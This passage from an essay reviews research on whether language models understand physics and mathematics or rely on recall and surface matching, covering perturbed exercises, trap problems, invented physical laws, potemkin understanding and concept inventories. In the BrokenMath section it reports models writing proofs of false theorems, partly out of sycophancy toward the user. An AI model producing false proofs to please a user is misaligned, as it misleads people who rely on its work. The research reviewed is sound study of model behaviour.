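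Researchers had Google's Gemini models write quantum field theory problems whose answers a program could check, then trained a small DeepSeek model on about 1,000 of the easier ones. One version learned by reward, as DeepSeek-R1 did, from 32 attempts at each problem. The other learned to imitate correct solutions written by a stronger model. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved before training and the gains after training, in percentage points.

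| Test problems | Before training | Gain from reward | Gain from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same type | 39.4 | +14.7 | +19.0 |
| Adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8 | +5.6 | +1.3 |
| Adapted from physics papers | 19.1 | +5.9 | +0.4 |
| TPBench | 25.7 | +5.7 | +3.3 |

Imitation and reward both helped most on new problems of the type the model had trained on. Imitation produced the larger gain on those problems, but little of it carried over to problems that people had written, while the gains from reward carried over better. The gains from reward were about as large on TPBench, which is mostly private, as on the two sets adapted from public sources, so contamination is unlikely to explain them.

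This is some evidence that training by reward teaches more than a trick for one set of problems. But all four tests require the answer as a computer program, so part of the gain may come from writing better programs. On a set of harder problems with several steps, the model's score rose only from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent after this training, and it solved none of the research problems in TPBench. The model was far smaller than the leading ones and was trained on a university budget, so the sizes of these gains are a poor guide to what companies achieve.

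Gemini had added notes to the problems to specify conventions such as signs. The researchers later noticed that some of these notes revealed much of the method. After they corrected the notes, the trained model's score on new problems of the same type fell from about 60 to 54 per cent.

### What a score predicts

A score on some problems can be used to predict performance on others from the same source. Since o4-mini got 96 per cent of the odd-numbered text problems right, it should do about as well on the even-numbered ones, whether it matches surface features or understands the problems' structure.

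A model that would fail 4 per cent of all problems like those in QFT-Bench would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 75 randomly chosen ones right, so even a perfect score leaves some room for failure. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but only for problems of the same kind. All 75 problems in QFT-Bench have a well-defined target and an exact formula for an answer, and unclear questions were rewritten until little ambiguity remained. A score on the benchmark therefore gives almost no information about how well a model would handle a case like the swinging sign, where nobody has set up the problem in advance.

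The overall score of 90 per cent also doesn't show which differences between problems matter. Researchers compared groups of problems and found that o4-mini scored 17 points lower on problems with pictures, but about the same on quantum theory as on mechanics. They can learn more by taking a problem that a model solves and changing one thing at a time.

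## What happens when the exercises are changed

Researchers take an exercise that a model can solve, keep the theory the same, and change something that recall or surface matching relies on, such as the numbers, the wording, or a condition that the usual method needs. If the score falls sharply, the model was probably relying on whatever changed, unless the new exercise is also harder.

Suppose a puck lies on a frictionless table, attached to opposite walls by two identical springs with no tension in either. If someone pushes the puck a little way along the line of the springs and lets go, the force pulling it back to the centre is proportional to its displacement x. The puck therefore moves in simple harmonic motion, and its period does not depend on the amplitude A, the largest displacement. If it takes 2 seconds to go back and forth with an amplitude of 1 centimetre, it also takes 2 seconds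 with an amplitude of 2 centimetres.

Now suppose the push is sideways, at right angles to the springs. If each spring has length L, a small displacement x stretches it by only about x²/2L, and only a fraction x/L of its pull points back to the centre. The restoring force is therefore proportional to the cube of the displacement:

x″ = −kx³.

The units are enough to work out how the period depends on the amplitude, without solving the equation. The left side is in metres per second squared, so k must be in units of 1/(metres² × seconds²). The period can depend only on k and A, and the only way to combine them into a number of seconds is 1/(A√k). The period is therefore a fixed number (about 7.4) times 1/(A√k), so doubling the amplitude halves the period.

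A solver that applies the harmonic oscillator rule because the exercise mentions springs and small displacements will answer 2 seconds. Lu and colleagues warn that language models may do this without checking that the rule applies, though they do not test it. If an experimenter knows in advance what answer the rule gives, a wrong answer that matches it suggests that the solver used the rule.

### New numbers and new wording

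The mildest change keeps the method and replaces the numbers or names. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned the school problems in GSM8K into templates, filled in new names and values, and found that the models of the time scored lower when the numbers changed. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Srivastava and colleagues on MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions. Scores fell by 58 to 80 per cent of their original value.

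Huang and colleagues then made their own mild changes to 279 of the hardest MATH problems and found much smaller drops. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94 per cent on the originals and 95 on the new versions, while GPT-4o went from 67 to 62. The scores of MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, show the effect of recall. They fell from 32 per cent to 7 on problems from MATH's training set, but rose from 5 to 8 on problems from its test set.

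All these models are now old. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, repeated the experiment with newer ones. They collected 436 problems from 13 textbooks, mostly on the physics and chemistry of the atmosphere. They produced five reworded versions of every problem, and five versions with new numbers for each of the 346 problems that allowed it. Each model answered by writing a short program, which a computer ran. They tested nine models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 16 settings in all.

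There was no statistically significant drop in any of the 16 settings, with either new numbers or new wording. Three of the 32 comparisons looked significant when taken individually, but chance alone would produce one or two, and in one of the three the model did better on the reworded problems. The experiment could still have missed a drop of less than about two points.

Ran and colleagues also looked for wrong answers that matched the answer to the original problem, which a model might give if it recognised the exercise and ignored the new numbers. At least two models did this on 12 of the problems. Recall of stored answers therefore explains very little of the models' performance on this set. The models could still be relying on surface matching, which changing only the numbers cannot detect.

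### Taking the help away

Textbooks often print the formulas or constants students need. Ran and colleagues removed such help from 169 of their problems. Of these, 158 lost at least one formula and 151 lost at least one standard constant. The answers stayed the same, and the team checked that each problem was still solvable. They gave both versions to four models, with extended reasoning turned off.

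| Model | Score with help (%) | Score without help (%) | Drop (points) | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 1.8 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 95.1 | 89.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 97.2 | 88.0 | 9.3 | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 87.6 | 69.0 | 18.5 | 37 | 4 |

The drops are calculated from unrounded scores. A "lost" problem is one that the model solved in most of its three runs with the help but not without it, and a "gained" problem is the reverse.

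Some of these drops may be noise. If the help made no difference, a model would be as likely to gain a problem as to lose one. A split at least as uneven as GPT-5.5's 4 losses to 2 gains would then occur about seven times in ten, and one at least as uneven as DeepSeek-V4-pro's 10 to 4 nearly one time in five. A split like DeepSeek-V4-flash's 14 to 1 would occur about once in a thousand times, and one like Qwen's 37 to 4 almost never. Those two weaker models clearly depended on the help, but GPT-5.5 may not have needed it.

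The experiment shows that a textbook's wording can hide large differences between models. Qwen trailed GPT-5.5 by about 10 points with the help and by 27 without it. But the experiment tests memory as well as structural grasp. When the formula isn't given, a model must choose the right one, which depends partly on grasp, and also remember it, so even a student who understood the physics perfectly could fail by forgetting a constant.

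### When the usual method stops working

The sideways puck is an example of a harder test, in which the exercise looks almost the same but the usual method gives the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues had 12 doctoral students write such versions of the same 279 problems.

In one original exercise, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The solver has to find the probability that the three were sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the new version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. When three neighbours are chosen, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, got this wrong in 10 of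 20 attempts. In about three of those 10, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

On the full set, o1-mini solved 94 per cent of the original exercises and 78 per cent of the changed ones, while GPT-4o fell from 67 per cent to 39. These drops are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues had asked for versions that needed more difficult skills. A model could fail because it used the old method or because it could not carry out the new one. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40 per cent of them to memorised methods or answers.

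Ran and colleagues designed their test to separate these explanations. They built 67 problems, which they call traps, by changing one condition in a textbook problem. For each trap, they recorded the wrong answer that the usual method would give, which was always at least 13 per cent away from the right one. This let them check whether a model that failed had given that answer. They counted a failure only if the model had solved the original problem, so that a model that didn't know the subject would not appear to have fallen for the traps.

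One trap concerns two balls on a frictionless surface, which someone pushes straight towards each other at equal speed v. Because the Earth rotates, each ball drifts to its right with acceleration fv, where f depends on the latitude. The solver has to find the speed at which the balls just miss. The usual method treats their paths as nearly straight. If their centres start a distance S apart, each ball reaches the midpoint after a time S/2v, having drifted fS²/8v to the side. They just miss if the two drifts add up to one diameter d, so

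v = fS²/4d.

This works when the balls are small compared with the distance between them. In the trap they are 4 centimetres across and their centres are only 8 centimetres apart, so they drift far enough for the curve of their paths to matter. The exact calculation gives

v = f(S² − d²)/4d,

and the usual formula is a third too high. Nine model settings attempted the problem three times each. Of the 27 attempts, 18 gave exactly the value from the usual formula and five were correct. Using the small-angle formula for a wide pendulum swing is the same kind of mistake, and traps of this kind were the hardest, with only 42 per cent of attempts correct.

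Across the 67 traps, models failed between 3 and 36 per cent of those whose original problem they could solve. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with extended reasoning had the lowest rate, and Qwen-3.5-9B without it had the highest. Extended reasoning lowered the failure rate of every model that Ran and colleagues tested with and without it. DeepSeek-V4-flash's rate, for example, fell from 21 per cent to 6 per cent.

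Ran and colleagues conclude that even the leading models are weak when a change of conditions rules out a familiar method. Their figures support a narrower claim, that the leading models usually notice the change but miss it in the same few cases. However, the 3 per cent failure rate is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 itself proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and Ran and colleagues kept only traps that a leading model could solve.

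### Harder, or only different

The pattern of wrong answers helps distinguish a trap from a problem that is merely difficult. One unaltered problem in the same collection requires a long calculation of the humidity in a rising cloud. Models solved it in 12 of 48 attempts. Their wrong answers were spread over more than forty powers of ten, and none except zero occurred twice. Models that make mistakes in a long calculation tend to reach different answers. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor explanation for why 18 attempts at the ball problem gave the same wrong number, which is also the number the usual method gives.

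Difficulty could still have played a part, because the exact calculation for the balls is harder than the usual one, and a solver might settle for the approximation. Another trap keeps the arithmetic of the original problem and changes only the sign of the answer. The original has an "east wind", which in meteorology means a wind from the east, while the trap has an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east. The temperature rises by 5 degrees for every 100 kilometres to the east, so an eastward wind of 20 metres per second brings in colder air and cools the place by 0.001 degrees per second. In 8 of the 27 attempts, the answer had the original sign. These attempts followed the familiar pattern instead of the words of the problem, though the trap tests careful reading as much as physics.

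People also do worse when a familiar-looking problem needs an unfamiliar method, as the research on physics students showed. To find out whether this hurts models more than people, researchers would have to give both groups the original and altered versions of each problem. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, tested both groups on altered problems only. They adapted 500 physics problems so that the answers would be hard to look up, and had 81 physics students at Peking University try eight each. The students got 62 per cent right, and the best model of spring 2025 got 37 per cent. Without scores on the original versions, the comparison doesn't show which group lost more from the unfamiliarity. If students did fall for the traps as often as the models, that would show that the students had sometimes relied on surface features too, not that the models had grasped the structure.

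### Laws of physics that nobody has seen

Another way to rule out recall is to change the physics. For *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) made 108 new laws by altering the mathematical form of 12 well-known ones, such as Newton's law of gravitation. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example in which gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². Doubling the distance then divides the force by 2.83 instead of 4.

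The model has to discover the new law by experiment. It chooses masses and distances, receives the resulting force, and proposes a formula. In the harder versions, the law is part of a larger system, and the model has to infer it from other measurements, such as how the bodies move, using additional laws the researchers supply. A formula counts as correct if it has the right form, even if the constants are wrong.

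GPT-5 found 76 per cent of the laws on average. It found 90 per cent when the changes were small and it could measure the quantity directly, but 40 per cent when the changes were largest and the system was most complex. An older model, GPT-4.1, found 6 per cent overall. GPT-5 cannot have recalled laws that Zheng and colleagues made up, so it must have worked them out from its measurements, probably with the real laws as a starting point.

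The failures are harder to interpret, because finding a law takes more than understanding a theory. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three smaller 2026 models on NewtonBench. With a basic set-up, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash found 38 per cent of the laws, its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 47 per cent, and Muse-Glimmer-30B 67 per cent. In a quarter of the Flash-Lite runs they examined, the model made claims that its own data did not support, and in another 16 per cent it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. They then had each model keep a record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against them, compare several candidates, and review the record before answering. Flash-Lite's score rose to 61 per cent without its being taught any more physics, so part of the original shortfall came from careless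 experimental work.

Larger models also struggle with this kind of task. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) had eleven leading models investigate simulated worlds in which objects move according to invented laws. The strongest models passed only half of the worlds, and they consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports that models often propose a better law than the one they finally choose.

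A more direct test of whether a model grasps mechanics would state the altered law and ask what follows from it. If gravity weakened as 1/r^1.5, a planet four times as far from its star as another would take 5.7 times as long to orbit it, instead of 8. A solver can derive this from Newton's second law in a few lines, but one that has only memorised Kepler's rule for the planets will answer 8.

### Proving what is false

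Researchers can also change a theorem to make it false and ask a model to prove it. A model that follows the reasons for each step should get stuck, while one that imitates the look of a proof can carry on to the end.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 false statements adapted from 2025 mathematics competition problems. A language model wrote the false versions, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and improved them. In one example, the original problem is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered problem is to prove that it has no such root.

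GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement 29 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48 per cent of the original problems, about as many as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini offered a proof of the false statement 38 per cent of the time. The ability to solve problems is therefore partly separate from the ability to notice false statements.

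Petrov and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5 failed only because the problems were hard. On the problems that asked for a proof from the start, it accepted the false version 48 per cent of the time if it had failed to solve the original, and 22 per cent if it had solved it. Difficulty clearly matters, but it doesn't explain all the failures, since GPT-5 also "proved" false statements whose true versions it had been able to prove. These figures are approximate because a small model judged which originals GPT-5 had solved.

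Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency to accept whatever the user says. A model told to prove a false statement may attempt a proof even if it could have found the mistake when asked whether the statement was true. Different instructions and extra training each reduced the problem, which suggests that sycophancy explains part of it, but neither eliminated it. The cause matters little to someone relying on the proof, but a false proof produced to please the user is weaker evidence that the model lacks understanding than one whose mistake the model could not have found.

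The problem first appeared with competition questions, and it persists even though models now do well on them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. It also reports that models frequently produced supposed proofs of false statements in a test with 87 such statements, based on research papers from February to April 2026.

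### From one theory of gravity to another

In all these tests, the experimenter changes the problem and watches for a failure. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) instead gave an LLM worked derivations in some theories of gravity and asked it for a similar derivation in another. This is close to what Kuhn thought students do with exemplars.

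The task was to find a theory's degrees of freedom, the quantities that can vary independently. A puck that moves along a line has one, because its position and speed at one moment determine everything it does afterwards. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, ten numbers describe the geometry of space and time at each point, but the theory has only two degrees of freedom. Physicists who modify the theory can accidentally add more. To find them, physicists work out how a perfectly smooth universe behaves, add small ripples, and use the equations to eliminate every ripple that depends on the others.

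Hell and Thiele set nine such problems. Eight came from a type of theory that Hell had recently helped to introduce, and nobody had published the solutions. They gave the problems to Claude Opus 4.6, which could run calculations in Maple, a computer algebra program. It solved five of the nine when given ten worked examples, and a different set of five when given three broadly chosen examples. It solved three when given only a written description of the method.

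Hell and Thiele then replaced one of the three examples with one that showed how to handle a step Claude had often got wrong, and added some advice, including what they meant by a "flat background". Claude now solved seven. They had chosen the new material after seeing its mistakes on these problems, so that figure is not a fair measure of how it would do on fresh ones.

Kuhn would have expected examples to teach more than a description of the method. But the examples also contained Maple code and the description did not, so some of the difference may come from knowing how to use Maple. Hell and Thiele ran each problem only once with each set of materials, so a difference between five and three out of nine could easily be luck. They also passed some solutions that skipped a step if the result was right.

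How Claude solved the problems is more informative than the totals. The ninth problem concerned a well-known theory, which Claude simplified with the standard trick of adding an extra field to remove some awkward terms. With the three broad examples, it adapted the trick to one of the unfamiliar theories and got the right answer. Copying an example would not have produced that solution. Hell and Thiele point out that the trick is valid only under a certain condition, which they treat as a minor subtlety.

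A different failure looks more like surface matching. The unfamiliar theories contain an extra field, and a complete derivation has to include ripples in that field as well as in the geometry. Unlike the earlier sets of examples, the last set didn't include a case like this. Claude failed two problems with that set, and both times it left out the ripples in the extra field.

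## Defining, recognising and using the same concept

Besides altering exercises, researchers can keep a single concept fixed and change the task. A student who has grasped simple harmonic motion, for example, should be able to define it, recognise cases of it and make up a new one. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that language models often defined a concept correctly and then failed to use it. They call such failures potemkins, after the sham villages Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

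### Why a short test works for people

No teacher can check every use of a concept, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short tests work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, let X be all the statements and examples that bear on a concept. An interpretation f assigns 1 to the items a person considers valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold, including f\*. A keystone set S is then a set of items for which

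if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Only someone who has the concept right can label every item in S correctly. The set must also be minimal, so that if the teacher drops any item, someone who has the concept wrong could label all the others correctly.

Suppose people interpret simple harmonic motion in only three ways. Some have it right, some think it means any motion that repeats, and some think it means any motion on a spring. The table gives each group's answers to four questions, along with those of an imaginary model.

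| Is this simple harmonic motion? | Correct | "Anything that repeats" | "Anything on a spring" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A weight bouncing on a hanging spring | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2. A ball bouncing on the floor without losing height | no | yes | no | no |
| 3. A pendulum swinging through one degree | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4. A puck pushed sideways between two untensioned springs | no | yes | yes | no |

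Question 4 is a keystone set by itself, because both mistaken groups get it wrong. Questions 2 and 3 together form another, because each mistaken group gets one of them wrong. Question 1 is useless to the teacher because everyone gets it right.

The model answers questions 2, 3 and 4 correctly, so it passes either keystone set. But it answers question 1 by saying that a weight bouncing on a spring is not in simple harmonic motion, a mistake none of the people would make. Question 1 is therefore a potemkin for this model, meaning a question about a concept that it gets wrong despite answering the keystone set correctly.

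Let F_l be the set of interpretations that models can hold, and F_h the set that people can hold. Keystone sets are valid tests for models if every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h, because the tests already expose all the human mistakes. Requiring F_l = F_h is stronger than necessary. The argument is sound, but experiments are needed to find out whether models have misunderstandings that people never have.

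### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined all 32, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct.

The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. They classified examples by saying whether each one fitted the concept. They generated examples under certain constraints, such as a haiku about friendship that contains the word "shield". They also edited examples so that they fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked for a length that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4. No such triangle exists,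 because 2 and 4 add up to 6, which is less than 7. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

When a model had defined a concept correctly, its average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying figure is twice the actual error rate, because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its error rate is then

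e = (1 − k)/2, and therefore 2e = 1 − k.

Doubling the error rate gives the fraction of questions on which the model had to guess, assuming that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. The correction is reasonable and makes classifying easier to compare with the other tasks, in which guessing rarely works. The models got about 28 per cent of the classification questions wrong, though a reader can easily take 0.55 to mean that they got most of them wrong. This is still a poor result for yes-or-no questions about concepts they had just defined. The figures for generating and editing are ordinary error rates.

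### Would people do any better?

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept clearly has understood it, but they did not give the same tasks to a group of people. Research on physics students gives good reason to doubt this assumption. Some of the graduate students whom Hestenes and colleagues interviewed could state Archimedes' principle without knowing what pushes a floating body up. If people can also memorise a definition without being able to use it, a definition is not a keystone, and a model that can define a concept but not use it has failed in the same way as some people do.

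Mancoridis and colleagues tried to meet this objection by enlarging the keystone set to require a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then checked whether the model could answer ten more classification questions. The extra requirements improved the results only modestly. The longer test is a useful reply because a person who passed it would be less likely to have merely memorised a definition. But the standard is strict, because a model that gets 90 per cent of such questions right would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

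They also point to individual mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. The triangle example is persuasive, but they picked these examples for that purpose, and some of the tasks were much harder. In one, the model had to invent a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both players choose at random and neither can gain by changing the odds. The first player had to take two actions with probabilities such as 0.3 and 0.7. This works only if those odds leave the second player indifferent between her own two options. If her options pay a and b when the first player takes the first action, and c and d when he takes the second, then

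0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d.

One solution is a = 7, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 3, and the first player's payoffs must balance in a similar way. Someone who understands the concept could easily fail to construct such a game. DeepSeek-R1 got about 9 per cent of its game theory classifications wrong but failed on 63 per cent of the games it generated, so the constraints probably caused some of its failures.

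There also seem to be mistakes in the marking. One sample question in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* describes a couple choosing whether to dress up for a date. The model has to make the game symmetric, so that the payoffs depend on what the players do and not on who they are. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both players 2 if they both dress up, 5 if they both dress down and −10 if they differ. GPT-4o gave the same payoffs, but with 3 instead of 2. Both games are symmetric, but only GPT-4o's answer was marked correct. A computer program marked the game theory edits, which make up about four fifths of all the editing answers, so a fault in the program could have changed the overall result noticeably.

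### When a model marks its own work

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own examples in a separate conversation and asked whether they fitted the concept. Their incoherence score is twice the rate at which a model disagreed with itself. It averaged 0.22, or disagreement about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

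The low scores are less reassuring than they look, because some of the examples contained their own labels. One non-example written by o3-mini, reproduced by Stanford AIMS Lab, ends by stating that it is a non-example, so the model only had to read the label it had written to classify it.

A model's answers can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In an example of the pseudocertainty effect, in which people treat a conditional outcome as certain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared two ways to win $1,000. The first gave a 25 per cent chance of winning, and the second gave a 75 per cent chance of reaching a stage where the win was guaranteed. Claude wrote that both gave a 25 per cent chance of winning, although the second gives 75 per cent. It later accepted the example, so the test counts its answers as coherent.

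Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test that works for any subject. When a model answered an exam question correctly, they had it write five related questions and answer them. The model also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, then marked both versions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The average failure rate was 0.62, again doubled, so the models marked about 31 per cent of the answers incorrectly.

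Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood something, either when it answered or when it marked, and that the test misses any wrong answers the model accepts. But a model can also disagree with itself because its question was unclear. The answer to "How long does a one-metre pendulum take to swing?" is 1.0 seconds in one direction or 2.0 seconds there and back. A model that understands pendulums could give one answer and mark by the other.

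The model was also instructed to reject any answer with a flaw in its reasoning, so a small slip could count as a misunderstanding of the concept. If it tried to spoil a correct answer but left it correct, accepting that answer also counted as a failure. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

### The same idea with 2026 models

All these models are now out of date. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the approach to five newer models, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The models also had to write the rule as a computer program, recognise pairs that follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

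Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual form but passed all five additional tasks on only 58 per cent. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. It is more informative to look at how often the models failed after writing a program that passed the puzzle's own examples. These are the failure rates for all five models together, calculated from the counts that Beger and colleagues report:

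| Task after a correct program | Public puzzles (%) | New puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising pairs that follow the rule | 7 | 19 |
| Making a new pair | 16 | 40 |
| Working backwards | 10 | 30 |

On public puzzles, which some of the models had trained on, the rates are well below those of 2025. On puzzles that Beger and colleagues made, the rates are closer to those of 2025, but these puzzles were harder and the models wrote only 128 correct programs for them. The change in subject from literary and psychological concepts to grids also rules out measuring progress by comparing the two studies. The 2026 study also has no human comparison on the additional tasks.

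Beger and colleagues stress that the models' wrong answers usually contradicted the models' own correct programs. This adds little information beyond the failure rates, because a program that is correct for a given grid must disagree with a wrong answer about that grid.

Some of the failures reflect general unreliability more than a gap between defining a concept and using it. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and gave it ten more versions of the tasks for each puzzle. It failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles. In another test on these puzzles, trying five different tasks once each exposed a failure 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent for trying one task five times. Changing the task therefore revealed only slightly more failures than repeating it. However, the sample excluded puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already failed a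 task, and a lasting gap would be most likely to appear in those.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models could apply one rule repeatedly. They made 1,600 new puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, with ten test grids for each puzzle. The best openly available model they tested solved 63 per cent of the grids, but no model solved all ten for more than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If its errors fell at random, a model that solved 63 per cent of the grids would solve all ten for only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. The models therefore seem to have been reliable on some rules and unreliable on others.

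The gap is narrowing in some other areas. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 93 to 96 per cent of cases correctly on one type of problem. GPT-5.1 scored 26 points lower at listing, but Claude scored only 8 points lower. Both models still had a large gap on computer code. People, too, would find it harder to produce a complete list than to make a single judgement. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study in the video game Minecraft, reports that leading models are rapidly getting better at applying what they know.

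### Do models make students' mistakes?

Multiple-choice tests give more direct evidence about whether F_l matches F_h, because researchers can compare the wrong options that models and students choose. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports that when the smallest model in the study was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the largest model. Picking one of the three wrong options at random would match it 33 per cent of the time. Models and students therefore share many mistakes, but there may also be mistakes that only models make.

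Concept inventories are a natural way to test whether a model understands a concept. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), GPT-4o's scores on physics inventories varied widely, with 32 per cent on one about quantum mechanics and 95 per cent on one about stars. But many inventories have been online for years, so a model may have memorised the answers.

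In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used 21 unpublished questions about how motion looks to different observers, which the models could not have memorised. They asked each model every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent, and GPT-5.2 73 per cent with its reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 reached about 85 per cent. A group of 267 first-year physics students averaged 62 per cent. The models' high scores are good evidence that they can apply familiar concepts to new situations.

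Some of the mistakes were very unlike the students'. In one question, Alice is on a moving boat, Roberto is sitting on a bridge, and a drone flies straight across the river. The solver has to say whether the drone's speed is greater for Alice than for Roberto. It is greater, because Alice also sees the drone move backwards along the river. If the boat moved at 3 metres per second and the drone at 4, Alice would measure √(3² + 4²) = 5. About 84 per cent of the students got this right. All 30 times, GPT-5.2 answered that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. It had misread the picture as showing the drone moving partly along the river, and its physics was correct for that situation.

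Tufino and colleagues found that on the six questions where GPT-5.2 did worst, its most common wrong answer was never the students' most common one. They also found that each model kept choosing the same wrong option, while students' errors were more spread out. The second difference is less informative, because asking one model 30 times is more like questioning one student repeatedly than like testing a class.

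Most of the models' errors came from misreading pictures, so they are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the physics. One exception was a question about a pendulum on a rigid rod in free fall. Gravity has no effect relative to the falling support, so the bob moves in a circle at constant speed. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 got this right 60 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it predicted that the bob would move in a straight line, then chose a parabola as the closest option. With reasoning on, it was always right, compared with only 31 per cent of the students.

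A high score on an inventory is strong evidence that a model does not share the common human misconceptions. It is weaker evidence that the model has no other misconceptions, because the wrong options are based on what students believe. If none of the options matches a model's misconception, the model might choose the right answer for a bad reason. GPT-5.2 did something similar on a question about a container of water sliding down a rough slope. Its answer had the water's surface steeper than the slope, which is impossible, but it misread the picture and picked the correct option.

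### Good explanations and good results

A person who can explain why something works can usually use it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether this holds for language models by asking them to improve a system, explain each change and predict its effects. An explanation counted as right if the measurements changed as it implied.

In one task, the model adjusted how a compiler translated a program into machine instructions. Its changes helped 72 per cent of the time, but its explanations were right only 41 per cent of the time, so in at least 31 per cent of attempts the change worked but the explanation was wrong. In one case, the model expected a program to run faster because the processor would find more of its data in fast memory. The program did run faster, by up to 1.3 per cent, but the processor found data there about as often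 as before.

The other task was to adjust the settings used to train a neural network. The model's explanations were right 90 per cent of the time, but its changes helped only 60 per cent. It once correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix raised the network's error on new data by about 50 per cent.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of this reversal, which Chacón Sartori calls a paradox. The model had direct evidence that training was unstable but only indirect measurements of what the processor was doing. Finding a fault can also be easier than fixing it. The measure of explanation is rough too, because a measurement can change as predicted by coincidence. The results still show that a convincing explanation and a successful result are separate pieces of evidence. The same is true of people. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed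 in 1977 that people often give sincere but false reasons for their own choices.

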